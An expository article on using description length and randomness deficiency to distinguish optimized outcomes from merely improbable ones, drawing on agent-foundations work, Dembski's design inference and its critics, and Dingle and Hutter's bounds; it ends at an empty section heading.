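# Can description length tell optimized outcomes from merely improbable ones?

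## Improbable outcomes, optimized outcomes and description length

The description length of an object is the number of bits in the shortest set of instructions that reproduces it exactly. A page filled with one repeated letter has a very short description, while a page of random letters has none much shorter than the page itself. Three researchers arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s, and it is now used in statistics, logic and physics. It also bears on whether an observer who sees only an outcome can tell that some process was aiming at it. This question comes from agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that looks for mathematical definitions of agents, goals and optimization.

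Improbability alone does not show that an outcome was optimized. If you toss a fair coin 1,000 times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, every possible string has the same probability, 2^-1000, or about one in 10^301. That includes the string for 1,000 heads in a row, even though that result would make anyone suspect the coin.

*The Miraculous Universal Distribution* (Kirchherr, Li and Vitányi, 1997) retells a story about a Dr Beattie, who was struck by having seen both the first and the last of the thousand numbered hackney coaches. Samuel Johnson told him that he had the same chance of seeing those two numbers as any other two. Laplace explained why such cases still strike us. A regular sequence is no less likely than any given irregular one, but regular sequences are far fewer, and a regular cause could explain them instead of chance. If letters on a table spell "Constantinople", we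 conclude that a person arranged them, but only because the word exists. Laplace's explanation depends on what else could have produced an outcome, rather than on how improbable the outcome is.

### Measuring optimization

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that later work in agent foundations builds on. It needs an *outcome*, the final state or output under examination, which we can write as a string of bits x. It also needs a *null distribution*: the probabilities the outcomes would have if nothing were optimizing. For the fair coin, that means 2^-1000 for each string. Last comes an *objective*, a rule f that ranks outcomes from best to worst and so expresses a goal in formal terms. *Optimization power* is then

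−log2 P(f(y) ≥ f(x)),

where y is a random draw from the null distribution. In words, it is the null probability of doing at least as well as the observed outcome, converted into bits. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are as good or better.

When a fair coin is tossed ten times and the objective favors heads, 11 of the 1,024 possible strings have nine heads or more. A string with nine heads therefore has an optimization power of log2(1024/11), or about 6.5 bits. Ten heads score the full 10 bits, and five heads score only 0.7, because 638 of the strings do as well or better. Each exact string had the same probability, 1/1024, so the scores differ only because of how the objective ranks the strings.

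A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the strength of the evidence for an optimizer depends on how probable the outcome would be with one present, as well as without one. The number of bits alone therefore doesn't measure that strength. Suppose any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimizer, even though the probability of getting an outcome at least that good by chance is only 1 in 1,024.

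A deeper difficulty is that the observer often does not know the objective, and for any string there is some objective that ranks it first. Yudkowsky himself asked how we know, when 30 tosses give a random-looking string, that no mind wanted exactly that string. He answered that a hypothesis about what a mind wants, and how powerful it is, is justified only if it reduces the total description length of what we observe, counting the length of the hypothesis itself.

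### The use of a test, and two hard cases

The practical motive comes from AI. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page of the research group Dovetail, says powerful AI systems are dangerous because they can strongly optimize their environment. The group therefore wants a formal definition of an optimizing system and practical methods, approximate if necessary, for recognizing one and estimating its strength and target. The page adds that the field has no accepted definition yet.

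Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), describes a more specific worry. A developer trains a neural network to choose actions that earn high reward. Unknown to the developer, the network may itself search for actions that score well on some other metric, which has tracked the reward so far but might not continue to. Filan would like to detect this by examining the algorithm before anyone runs it. A test on outcomes needs no access to the mechanism, but it can be applied only after there are outcomes to examine.

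A ball in a valley makes trouble for almost any definition of optimization. Suppose the valley is divided into 1,024 equal patches, and the ball comes to rest in the lowest patch wherever it is released. If the null distribution makes every patch equally likely and the objective favors low ground, the ball scores 10 bits, the same as ten heads in ten coin flips, though it only rolled downhill. Putting gravity into the null distribution would make the resting place nearly certain and bring the score down to about zero. But the same move would also rule out real optimizers, because a null distribution that included the full code of a chess program would make its winning moves just as certain. Dovetail accepts that such basins are optimizers of a dull kind and reserves the word "agents" for the more interesting class.

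The other is a bottle cap, an example that Filan credits largely to Abram Demski. Under many definitions, a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system were absent or did something random. The cap keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill, so by such a definition it optimizes for water in the bottle, though it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose.

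One reply is that "a rigid object of this shape" describes the cap more simply than any talk of goals. Filan grants that this rescues Yudkowsky's version, so he adds a second example, his liver, which is harder to describe. He could earn nothing without it, yet it seems wrong to say that it is optimizing his bank balance. He later noticed that the definition also misses some optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* he looks for optimizers that do not raise the objective above what it would have been without them. A chess engine with an identical spare ready to take over would be one.

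A reader of Filan's essay gave the most useful response for a test on outcomes, observing that real optimizers produced both the cap and the liver. Someone who infers from the full bottle that an optimizer was at work would be right about the bottle's history, and wrong only in identifying the cap as the optimizer. The same defence does not work for the ball, because the valley could have formed without a designer.

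### Description length made exact

The length of a description means little until we fix the language it is written in. A *universal machine* is a computer that can run every program, given unlimited memory. Any general-purpose programming language, such as LISP or Java, provides one. Once we have chosen a universal machine, the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts, counting any data the program reads. By convention, no valid program is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where each one ends.

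Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, dates the idea of algorithmic complexity, K(x), to Solomonoff in 1964, Kolmogorov in 1965 and Chaitin in 1966. He stresses that it applies to an individual object. This makes it a candidate for judging a single outcome. Shannon's entropy, the older measure of information, is an average over a probability distribution, so it assigns no value to a single string.

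Suppose a program can also read some other data, y, without adding to its own length. The shortest program for x then has K(x|y) bits, a number called the *conditional complexity* of x given y. Fourteen letters picked at random from an alphabet of 26 take about 66 bits to specify. But if y is a dictionary of 131,072 words that includes "Constantinople", the word on Laplace's table, we can specify that word with 17 bits for its position plus a short instruction to look it up. If y were a dictionary of another language, the saving could vanish.

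The choice of machine might seem to make all this arbitrary. The *invariance theorem* limits the damage: for any two universal machines there is a constant C such that

|K1(x) − K2(x)| ≤ C for every string x.

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, prove the theorem in a few lines. One can write a LISP program that translates Java into LISP. Putting this translator in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP description of x. The shortest LISP description therefore exceeds the shortest Java description by at most the length of the translator, which does not depend on x. A translator in the other direction gives the other half of the inequality. However, the theorem does not limit the size of C, and for a string of only 1,000 bits the constant can matter.

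Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, which can be shown by counting programs. There is at most one program of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on, so fewer than 2^990 programs are shorter than 990 bits. Each outputs at most one string, and there are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, so fewer than one in 2^10, or 1,024, have K(x) below 990. In general, fewer than a fraction 2^-k of the strings of length n have K(x) < n − k. For k = 100, the fraction is below one in 10^30. The argument assumes only that a description picks out one string, so it also holds for any possible file compressor.

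K(x) also has an upper limit, because a program can always contain the string and an instruction to print it. Marking where a 1,000-bit string ends takes about 20 more bits, so K(x) is at most about 1,020 plus a constant for the instruction. Nearly all 1,000-bit strings therefore have a complexity close to 1,000.

### Six test outcomes

Each string below is 1,000 bits long and has probability 2^-1000 under the fair-coin null distribution. The strings differ in how they are produced.

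- A is the record of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin.
- B is 1,000 ones.
- C is the first 1,000 binary digits of π, beginning 11001001000011111101.
- D is the best string under a short rule that is very hard to satisfy, the low-autocorrelation rule.
- E is the lowest-energy state of a model magnet with random couplings.
- F is B after encryption with a 128-bit key.

No process was aimed at producing A. B is the best possible string for anyone who wants heads, but a two-headed coin would also produce it, with no more purpose than the ball in the valley. The digits of C look random, but a calculation fixes every one of them without comparing alternatives or preferring any result.

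D comes from a real engineering problem. Each 1 counts as +1 and each 0 as −1. When a copy of the string is shifted by k places against the original, the autocorrelation C_k is the sum of the products of the overlapping pairs. The energy of the string is the sum of the squares of C_k over all shifts from 1 to 999, and D is the string with the lowest energy. For four bits, 1111 has autocorrelations of 3, 2 and 1 and an energy of 14, whereas 1110 has 1, 0 and −1 and an energy of 2. Low-energy strings make good radar pulses because they match shifted copies of themselves poorly, which lets the receiver time the echo precisely. *Prioritizing Search Space Regions in the Low Autocorrelation Binary Sequences Problem* (Pšeničnik, Bošković and colleagues, 2026) also mentions their use in satellite navigation and in radar tests of the curvature of space-time.

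At 1,000 bits, random strings have an average energy of 499,500. Packebusch and Mertens (2015), in *Low Autocorrelation Binary Sequences*, report an explicit construction that would give a string with an energy of about 79,000. An unproven estimate by the engineer Marcel Golay puts the minimum near 41,000. B has the highest possible energy, so the best outcome under one objective can be the worst under another.

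Nobody knows what D is. The only exact method is a search through the possibilities, and Packebusch and Mertens's best version takes time proportional to N × 1.73^N for strings of N bits. They reached N = 66, which took about 55 days on 248 processor cores, and Pšeničnik and colleagues still gave 66 as the limit in July 2026. At N = 1,000 the formula gives roughly 2^800 steps. D is still well defined if we have a rule for ties. Reversing a string, swapping its ones and zeros, or flipping every second bit leaves the energy unchanged, so up to eight equivalent strings can share the minimum. We take D to be the minimum-energy string that comes first in numerical order.

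E also minimizes an energy, but its objective has a long description. The system consists of 1,000 tiny magnets, each pointing up (1) or down (0), and each of the 499,500 pairs has a coupling, a random number drawn once and then kept. A positive coupling lowers the energy when the two magnets agree, and a negative one lowers it when they differ. No arrangement gives every pair its lower energy. For example, if the couplings among three magnets are all negative, two of the magnets must still agree. Physicists call such a system a spin glass. Packebusch and Mertens contrast spin glasses with D, whose energy rule has no random ingredient although its best strings look highly disordered. D's rule fits on one line, while E's includes a table of 499,500 random numbers. Turning every magnet over leaves the energy the same, so E is defined as the version that starts with a 1.

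F begins with a key chosen by 128 coin tosses. A standard cipher stretches the key into a stream of 1,000 bits, and the sender flips each bit of B that lines up with a 1 in that stream. Designers of such ciphers aim for output that nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish from coin tosses. Anyone with the key can undo the flips and recover 1,000 ones.

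## Compressibility as evidence against chance

For any string, some objective ranks it first, so an observer who picks the objective after seeing the outcome can assign the full 1,000 bits of optimization power even to A, the record of fair tosses. In the same way, any system that changes over time can be described as perfectly optimized for reaching the state where it ended. If the system varies continuously, each exact end state has probability zero and the score is infinite. Decision theory has a similar problem, because one can always attribute to an agent preferences that the actual outcome satisfies perfectly.

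Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, answers that probability theory has already solved this problem for a suspicious coin. After 20 heads in a row we give up the fair coin, because another explanation makes the heads far more likely and was not too far-fetched to begin with. In Altair's example, the coin is fair with prior probability 0.999 and always lands heads with prior probability 0.0001. (The remainder covers other kinds of bias.) A fair coin gives 20 heads with probability 2^-20, about one in a million, and the always-heads coin gives them with probability 1. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

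(0.0001 × 1) / (0.999 × 2^-20) ≈ 105.

The odds are now about 105 to 1 against the fair coin. With these priors, the always-heads coin becomes more probable than the fair coin at the 14th head.

Now suppose the 20 tosses give a jumble. A coin rigged to produce exactly that jumble would also have given it with probability 1. But there are 1,048,576 possible strings, each with its own rigged coin. If these coins share the prior of 0.0001 equally, each gets about 10^-10. After the tosses, the odds of the coin rigged for the observed jumble against the fair coin are about 1 to 10,000, the same as the odds before the tosses that the coin was rigged for any string at all. The tosses show which string a rigged coin would have to be rigged for, but they don't make rigging more likely.

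So the answer depends on which explanations deserve more than an equal share of the prior weight. Altair treats every program as a possible explanation and gives shorter ones more weight. In the usual version, a program of L bits has a prior weight of 2^-L. A program that outputs the observed n-bit string x gives it probability 1, while a fair coin gives it 2^-n, so the program's weight relative to chance is 2^(n − L). The shortest such program, whose length is K(x), has the largest advantage, n − K(x) bits. This advantage is large for a run of heads and about zero for a typical jumble.

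### Randomness deficiency

The same idea works for any null distribution P. The *randomness deficiency* of an outcome x is

d(x) = −log2 P(x) − K(x|P).

The first term is the length of x in the optimal code for P, which assigns about m bits to an outcome of probability 2^-m. The second term is the conditional complexity of x, given a description of P as input. The deficiency is therefore the number of bits that the best description of x saves compared with P's code.

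If P is the true distribution, large deficiencies are rare: the probability that d(x) is k or more is at most 2^-k. A blog post, *Proving a theorem of Ewert, Marks, and Dembski* (2014), gives a short proof. It starts from a fact about programs. Suppose we feed the universal machine coin tosses in place of a program. It will read any particular program of L bits with probability 2^-L. No valid program is the beginning of another, so one sequence of tosses can't start with two of them, and these probabilities add up to at most 1. Counting only the shortest program for each x gives

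Σ 2^-K(x|P) ≤ 1.

By the definition of d, every outcome with d(x) ≥ k has P(x) ≤ 2^-k × 2^-K(x|P). The 2^-K(x|P) terms sum to at most 1, so these outcomes have a total probability of at most 2^-k.

We can also read the result as a bet. A gambler who doubts P stakes one dollar and receives 2^d(x) dollars when x appears. If P is true, the expected payment is Σ P(x) × 2^d(x), which equals Σ 2^-K(x|P) and so is at most one dollar. The gambler can expect a profit only if P is wrong.

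The proof works with any other input y in place of P, provided y is fixed before the outcome is known. If y could be a copy of x, a few bits would describe any string, and every outcome would look special again.

An ordinary statistical test checks for one particular fault, such as too many heads or too few long runs. Randomness deficiency covers every fault that a program could test for, up to an allowance for the program's length. Nobody can compute K(x|P) in general, but any known program that outputs x given P sets a lower bound on the deficiency.

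For the test strings, P is the distribution of 1,000 fair tosses, so the first term is 1,000 bits each time.

- A needs a program that contains nearly all its bits. Its deficiency is about zero, and the chance that it reaches even 10 bits is at most 1 in 1,024.
- B needs only an instruction to print ones up to the length that P supplies. If that takes 100 bits, the deficiency is 900 and the bound is below one in 10^270.
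- C needs a program that calculates π. If that takes 400 bits, the deficiency is 600 and the bound is below one in 10^180.

The figure for C is the least certain. In a language that uses eight bits per character, a 125-character program takes 1,000 bits, which leaves no deficiency. A longer stretch of π would remove the doubt, because each further digit adds a bit to the first term while the program hardly grows.

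### Simple mechanisms that fail the same test

A large deficiency is evidence against P, but not for any particular alternative. B and C both fail the test decisively, yet a process with no aim could produce either. Yudkowsky argues similarly in *Measuring Optimization Power* that we need not suppose a coin wants to land heads if we can just say that it always does. In his view, talk of optimization is justified when we can predict a narrow final result but not the steps that lead to it.

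Lodestone, a naturally magnetic rock, is a physical counterpart of B. Its iron atoms act as tiny magnets. Above a critical temperature they point in random directions, and below it they line up as the rock gives off heat. If we write 1 for each atom that points in the shared direction, we get a string of ones far longer than B, even though nothing was aiming to produce it.

Pulsars show how a regular signal could be mistaken for the work of an intelligent source. Elsberry and Shallit (2009), in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*, recall that in 1967 Jocelyn Bell detected radio pulses from space that repeated every 1.337 seconds. At least once, the signal lasted 30 minutes without a break, or about 1,340 pulses. Her team considered an intelligent source and half-jokingly named the signal LGM-1, for "little green men". They dropped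 the idea after measurements of the source's position ruled out an origin on Earth and similar signals turned up in other parts of the sky. It seemed implausible that several civilizations were sending them. The accepted explanation is a spinning neutron star. The pulses' regularity was good evidence against noise, but the team needed other facts to choose between a transmitter and a star.

Altair's argument has the same limit. It favors some nonrandom mechanism over chance, but an optimizer is only one such mechanism. He suggests two further checks that require information beyond the outcome: whether the process still reaches the same target in other environments, and whether it contains a stored criterion, sensors and the means to act on what they detect.

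### Dembski's specified complexity

William Dembski, a mathematician and theologian, made the best-known attempt to infer a designer from a pattern. He argues for intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than natural selection does. In *The Design Inference* (1998), he looked for outcomes that are both "complex" and "specified". By complex he means improbable, not high in Kolmogorov complexity. A specified outcome fits a pattern that someone could have given independently of it, as when an arrow hits a target painted before the shot. Dembski first checks whether a natural law explains the outcome, then whether chance does, and infers design if neither does. His strictest threshold is a probability of 10^-150, or about 500 bits, which is meant to allow for every chance event in the history of the universe.

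One of his examples is Nicholas Caputo, a New Jersey official whose job was to assign the order of parties on ballots fairly. Caputo, a Democrat, put the Democrats first 40 times out of 41. A fair coin would favor them at least 40 times with probability 42 × 2^-41, about one in 52 billion. Optimization power is calculated the same way, and if the objective is the number of times Democrats come first, the record scores 35.6 bits.

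Elsberry and Shallit also use description length to reject the fair coin. They suppose that the record can be described in at most 10 bits, so the probability that a fair coin would produce so simple a record is at most 2^-30, about one in a billion. But they do not accept that this implies design. A gangster might have dictated Caputo's choice on all but one occasion. Caputo might have had an illness that stopped him from writing "Republican", or have used a two-headed coin without knowing it. Some of these explanations involve design and others do not, but all of them give the same string of bits. A record of whether the temperature in Tucson fell below freezing each night could also have the same form.

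They also object to how Dembski chooses his null distributions. He discusses a 1,000-bit signal, adapted from the film *Contact*, in which runs of ones spell out the prime numbers up to 89. Under the fair-coin distribution, its probability is about 10^-301. If the source emits ones 97.7 percent of the time, their share in the signal, the probability rises to 2.8 × 10^-48. If the source sends 24 randomly chosen primes below 100, it is 2.8 × 10^-34. The last two figures are far above Dembski's threshold, and we can't tell from the signal alone which distribution is right.

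Dembski also claims that chance and natural law, alone or together, cannot generate specified complexity. Elsberry and Shallit answer with a simple procedure. It starts with an empty string, and at each step it picks a random bit and adds it to both ends. After 500 steps the result is a 1,000-bit palindrome, a string that reads the same in both directions. Only 2^500 of the 2^1000 possible strings are palindromes, so under the fair-coin distribution the result has 500 bits of specified complexity, just enough to pass Dembski's threshold. Its randomness deficiency is also close to 500 bits, because a program can produce the string from one half and an instruction to mirror it.

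Their other example, a program that finds a shortest round trip through all the cities on a square grid, does optimize. It chooses at random among the many trips that are equally short. For a grid of 20 by 20 cities, their formula gives the trip roughly 2,400 bits of specified complexity, measured against a random order of visits. When evolutionary programs produce such results, Dembski usually replies that the programmer smuggled the information in. But this program's only input is the size of the grid, and on a large enough grid the trip has more bits than the program and its input together.

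### The algorithmic version

Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2014), in *Algorithmic Specified Complexity*, replaced the loose idea of a specification with description length. Their score is

−log2 P(x) − K(x|C),

where C is a *context*, meaning background knowledge such as a dictionary or the laws of physics. This is randomness deficiency with C as the machine's input in place of P. The same 2^-k bound applies if the context is fixed in advance. *Proving a theorem of Ewert, Marks, and Dembski* is scathing about their own proof of the bound but confirms that the theorem is correct. The post also complains that the formula mixes two kinds of information, Shannon's and Kolmogorov's. That objection is weaker, since both terms are lengths of descriptions in bits.

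The score accounts for patterns chosen after seeing the outcome, as a poker hand shows. There are 2,598,960 possible hands, so each has an improbability of 21.3 bits. To describe a royal flush, Ewert and colleagues first name one of ten types of hand, which takes 3.3 bits, and then one of the four royal flushes, which takes 2. The score is the remaining 16 bits, apart from a constant for the program. By the bound, a score that high has a probability of at most about one in 65,000. The actual probability of a royal flush is ten times smaller, one in 649,740. The factor of ten comes from allowing for a choice among ten types after seeing the cards. An observer who invents an elaborate pattern to fit a particular hand needs a longer description, which lowers the score in the same way.

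The scores depend heavily on the null distribution and the context, as their example of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" shows. The sentence has 43 characters, and the scores again leave out a constant for the program.

| Null distribution | Context | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random bits, 32 per character | Alphabet | 1,161 |
| Random letters | Alphabet | −11 |
| Random letters | Dictionary of 615,100 words | 25 |
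| Random letters | Dictionary of 10 words, including all those used | 168 |

The 1,161 bits don't depend on the text being English. *Order, Organization, and Randomness*, a philosophy preprint, points out that 43 random letters would score the same, because the chosen encoding pads every letter with zeros. The last two rows differ only in the dictionary. Someone who hadn't seen the sentence would be unlikely to choose a ten-word dictionary containing all its words, so the bound does not cover the 168 bits. Ewert and colleagues accept that a suitable context can give any object a high score and that the context must be independent of the object. They illustrate the role of context with Arabic writing, which looks like scribble to people who can't read it.

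They also make clear that the score tests only the stated null distribution. For a coin that lands on 1 two thirds of the time, they report a score of about 343 bits against the fair coin, but they calculated the entropy with natural logarithms. In bits, the entropy is 0.918 per toss and the score is about 62, which is still ample to reject the fair coin. The score against the correct biased coin is −20. For proteins that fold, they obtain about 256 bits against a uniformly random gene, and add that Darwinian evolution does not choose genes uniformly. The result therefore rules out uniformly random choice of genes, which evolutionary biologists do not propose.

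The paper answers the objection that a simple natural process might produce any compressible object. A short program may take an astronomically long time to run, in which case its existence is no reason to expect a natural process to produce the same result. The authors add that right angles have short descriptions but are not typical of nature, and that waves do not write English on beaches. The argument about running time is sound for objects whose short programs are all slow, but it doesn't apply to B, C or the palindrome, which fast programs can produce. Right angles are not a reliable sign of design either, because salt crystallizes in cubes.

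### The bound and the inference to design

Dembski's supporters and critics could agree on the mathematics. If an outcome has a deficiency of k bits, either the null distribution is wrong or an event with probability at most 2^-k has occurred. They disagree about what follows once the null distribution is rejected. Elsberry and Shallit hold that we must compare design directly with the natural alternatives, as Bell's team did. Otherwise, they warn, we will credit a designer with anything whose history is obscure. On their reading, specified complexity detects at most the output of simple computations, which can occur naturally in many ways. For example, a pile of sand in an idealized model can act as a universal computer.

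Dembski (2012), in *Detecting Design by Eliminating Chance*, grants that specified complexity does not logically entail an intelligent agent, but maintains that it is a reliable criterion for one. A criterion's reliability depends on how often it gives false alarms, and Dembski's treatment of possible false alarms makes that rate hard to check. Elsberry and Shallit quote his response to the suggestion that the natural nuclear reactors at Oklo, in Gabon, might meet the criterion. He wrote that, at worst, a positive result would show that some natural objects thought to involve no design actually do.

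Dembski has replied briskly to his critics. Shallit (2005), in *Response to Dembski's Accusations*, reports that Dembski dismissed his criticisms as mostly trivialities, though they concern the choice of distributions and the coherence of "specification". The biologist Felsenstein had said that the theorem Dembski needed does not exist, and in *Does CSI enable us to detect Design?* (2013) he quotes Dembski's answer that such criticisms "don't hold water". According to *Dembski and Ewert wish upon a star* (2024), the second edition of *The Design Inference* replaces the older criterion with the algorithmic one. This makes the argument about chance more exact but does not change the step from there to design.

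*Order, Organization, and Randomness* offers a better defense. Dembski's procedure tests for natural laws before chance, so it can accept a neutron star as the explanation of a pulsar. And although we sometimes cannot rule out a natural mechanism, in other cases we easily can. Both points are fair, but then we are separating the cases by our knowledge of what nature can do, and the number of bits adds nothing. In 1967, before anyone had an explanation for pulsars, the procedure could have given the wrong answer.

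The preprint is more critical of the new edition, in which Dembski and Ewert calculate that the text of the Gettysburg Address has an improbability of 7,286 bits, while its title, at 20 bits a word, describes it in 40. The preprint objects that a title names a text without compressing it, since we could just as well name some jumble "Random Sequence #1". It also rejects contexts altogether, which is too strong, because the bound holds for any input fixed beforehand. A title is a legitimate description for a machine that already has a library containing the speech. In that case, the short description shows that the text was copied from the library, but not how the original came about.

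Its main objection is that the test misses many things that have a purpose. Texts, machines and genomes need long descriptions, much as noise does, so compressibility measures their order but not their organization. Elsberry and Shallit note that researchers who tried hard to compress DNA had shrunk it only slightly.

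## How far an optimized outcome can be compressed

How far we can compress an optimized outcome depends mainly on how long a description its objective needs. Dingle and Hutter (2026) express this as an inequality in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*. Their paper develops Dingle's argument about regular shapes in nature (*Optima and Simplicity in Nature*, 2022).

### Describing an outcome by its rank

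Let X be the set of possible outcomes, f the objective and n the size of the problem, such as the length of the strings. If we sort X from best to worst, each outcome has a rank r, from 1 for the best to |X|, the number of outcomes, for the worst. A program can then reproduce any outcome from its rank:

1. List all members of X in a fixed order.
2. Calculate f for each one.
3. Sort them from best to worst, keeping tied outcomes in the order of the list.
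4. Print the outcome in place r and halt.

The program has to contain descriptions of X, f and r. The instructions for listing, sorting and printing have a fixed length, so

K(x|n) ≤ K(X|n) + K(f|n) + K(r|n) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on the problem or the outcome. K measures a program's length and ignores its running time, so the bound holds even if the sorting would outlast the universe.

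Describing the set X often adds almost nothing to the description length. "List all strings of n bits" is a short instruction, although most of those strings have no short description. Dingle and Hutter compare this with Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible book of 410 pages. A trivial program generates the whole library, but specifying one book usually takes hundreds of pages.

### From optimization power to compressibility

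Dingle and Hutter concentrate on the best and worst outcomes, but their bound also covers partial success. Suppose that all 2^n strings are equally likely and that x has an optimization power of b bits. By definition, a fraction 2^-b of the strings do at least as well as x, which makes 2^(n − b) strings. The rank of x is therefore at most 2^(n − b). We can write it in n − b bits once we know b, and b itself takes about log2 n bits. This gives

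K(x|n) ≤ n − b + K(f|n) + O(log n).

Under this null distribution the randomness deficiency is n − K(x|n), so

d(x) ≥ b − K(f|n) − O(log n).

The optimization power has to exceed the length of the objective before the bound guarantees any compressibility. For n = 1,000 and b = 200, the description of x has these parts, apart from the constant:

| Part | Bits with a 50-bit objective | Bits with a 500-bit objective |
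|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50 | 500 |
| Value of b | 10 | 10 |
| Rank | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 860 | 1,310 |

With the 50-bit objective, x has a deficiency of at least 140 bits, which fair tosses would produce with a probability of at most 2^-140, or one in 10^42. If the observer had named the objective in advance, the 200 bits would have had a probability of 2^-200, or one in 10^60. The 60-bit difference arises because the observer didn't know beforehand what to look for. With the 500-bit objective, the description is longer than the string, so the bound guarantees nothing, and x may look exactly like coin tosses. For an objective that long, the bound guarantees a deficiency only when b exceeds about 510.

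The inequality also limits an observer who invents an objective to fit the outcome. Because A has a deficiency of about zero, its score under any objective can't be much higher than the objective's length. The objective "Be exactly A" scores A at the full 1,000 bits but takes about 1,000 bits to state. This matches Yudkowsky's rule about total description length.

The largest value of b − K(f|n) over all objectives equals the randomness deficiency, up to the logarithmic term. The inequality shows that it can't be larger. The objective "match the output of the shortest program for x" reaches this value, because it gives b = n and is hardly longer than K(x|n). A large deficiency therefore means that some objective gives the outcome a score well above the objective's own length, but not that any process used that objective, as C shows with "match the digits of π".

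### Simple and complex problems

Dingle and Hutter sort optimization problems into four cases, according to whether the problem and its best outcome are simple or complex. In the easiest case, the problem is simple and the optimum is visibly simple. If the objective is the number of ones in a string, the best string is all ones. Their biological example uses RNA, a chain molecule that folds as its bases pair with one another. If each folding pattern is scored by the number of RNA sequences that adopt it, the pattern with no pairs scores highest.

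A simple problem can also have an optimum that looks complex. Dingle and Hutter give the example of matching the digits of π, and D is a less contrived example. If the low-autocorrelation rule and the ranking instructions together take 400 bits, D has a deficiency of about 600 bits, though nobody has seen D. Following an argument of Vitányi's, Dingle and Hutter expect such cases to be unusual in nature, because physical objectives rarely contain a universal computer that could generate irregular patterns. D is a reason for some caution about this expectation, since its one-line rule contains no such computer either.

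In the third case, both the problem and its optimum are complex. When 100 people have to fill 100 jobs, the objective includes a table of 10,000 numbers showing how well each person suits each job. If the table is random, describing the best assignment typically takes about log2(100!) bits, or 525, as many as describing a random assignment.

E belongs to this case too, and a symmetry shows why it is incompressible. If each coupling is as likely to be negative as positive, reversing the signs of one magnet's 999 couplings gives an equally probable table. The new table's best arrangement is the old table's best arrangement with that magnet turned over. Every string that starts with a 1 therefore has the same chance of being E. E is the best of 2^1000 arrangements, tied only with its mirror image, so it has an optimization power of 999 bits. Yet without the couplings, no test can distinguish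 E from a record of fair tosses whose first bit is 1.

To tell whether an optimum is complex, Dingle and Hutter also propose dividing the complexity of the problem once we know the optimum by its complexity before. A ratio near 0 implies a complex optimum, because the optimum then contains most of the information in the problem. A ratio near 1 can also occur with a complex optimum, although they say it implies a simple one. E is a counterexample. Its table takes at least 499,500 bits, and knowing the 1,000 bits of E can shorten that by only about 0.2 percent, so the ratio is at least 0.998 even though E is incompressible. The difference between the two complexities is a better guide, because it equals the complexity of the optimum up to a logarithmic term.

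Finally, a complex problem can have a simple optimum. If all the couplings are positive but vary in strength, the table is still long, but the best arrangement is for all the magnets to point the same way, whatever the exact strengths. RNA provides many natural examples. Each sequence defines a different problem, finding the fold with the lowest energy, yet many long, random sequences share the same simple fold.

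A test for compressibility can therefore miss an optimized outcome, as it misses E. It can also flag an outcome that was not optimized. The last of 2^n ranks is as easy to describe as the first, so the worst outcome under a simple objective is as compressible as the best. For someone who wants heads, 1,000 tails is the worst result, and it has almost the same description length as B. The string exactly halfway down the ranking also has a short description.

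A simple outcome also doesn't show which objective it serves. Dingle and Hutter point out that two simple objectives are far more likely to share an optimum than two random ones, because both optima come from the small set of simple outcomes. Fewer than 2^51 strings have descriptions of at most 50 bits. If we treat those strings as equally likely optima, two simple objectives share an optimum with a probability above 2^-51, compared with 2^-1000 for random objectives. Dingle mentions the sphere, which has the least surface area for its volume and so loses the least heat. Mathematicians also believe that it packs less densely than any other convex shape.

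### Information shared with the objective

E has a short description given the couplings. The ranking program can read the couplings from its input, so the description needs only the energy rule, a rank of 1 and the program's fixed instructions. If these take 100 bits, the deficiency of E given the couplings is about 900 bits. The 2^-k bound also applies here, provided the couplings were fixed before the outcome.

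The same reasoning works for any objective. If f is part of the input, its length no longer counts, and K(x|f,n) ≤ n − b + O(log n). Rearranging gives

b ≤ [n − K(x|n)] + [K(x|n) − K(x|f,n)] + O(log n).

The first bracket is the randomness deficiency of x alone. The second is the information x shares with the objective, measured as the number of bits that knowing the objective saves in describing x. Apart from the logarithmic term, every bit of optimization power must therefore appear either as compressibility of the outcome or as information shared with the objective. Almost all of the optimization power is in the first bracket for B and in the second for E. In the earlier example with b = 200 and a 500-bit objective, the two brackets add up to at least about 190 bits, but the inequality does not determine how those bits are divided between them.

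An observer who suspects that something optimized E should therefore examine its surroundings as well as the string. But the amount of information the string and the couplings share is the same in both directions, up to a logarithmic term, so it does not show which came first. Someone could have chosen the couplings to suit an existing string. Even if the couplings came first, a magnet that cools slowly enough could settle into E by itself, as the ball settles in the valley.

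Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, applies shared information to devices that keep something steady. He treats a regulator R and the world W around it as two programs that exchange signals, and defines the information they share as

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R),

where K(W,R) is the length of the shortest description of both. Then he compares the world's output with the regulator on and off. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room's temperature within a narrow, regular pattern, whereas without it the record follows the weather and the people in the room. Let Δ be the number of bits by which the regulator shortens the description of the output. Under the same 2^-L prior as in Altair's argument, the posterior probability of any particular pair is at most a constant times 2^(M(W:R) − Δ).

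Ruffini's bound on the probability of each pair of regulator and world is sound, but it does not support his conclusion that a large Δ makes it exponentially unlikely that the two share little information. A vast number of individually improbable pairs can together be probable. For example, a machine might print a stored random string until someone presses a switch, and then print zeros. The switch makes the output much simpler without sharing any information with the string, and there is one such machine for every possible string. Ruffini grants that a single compressible episode does not establish shared information.

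### Goals stored inside the system

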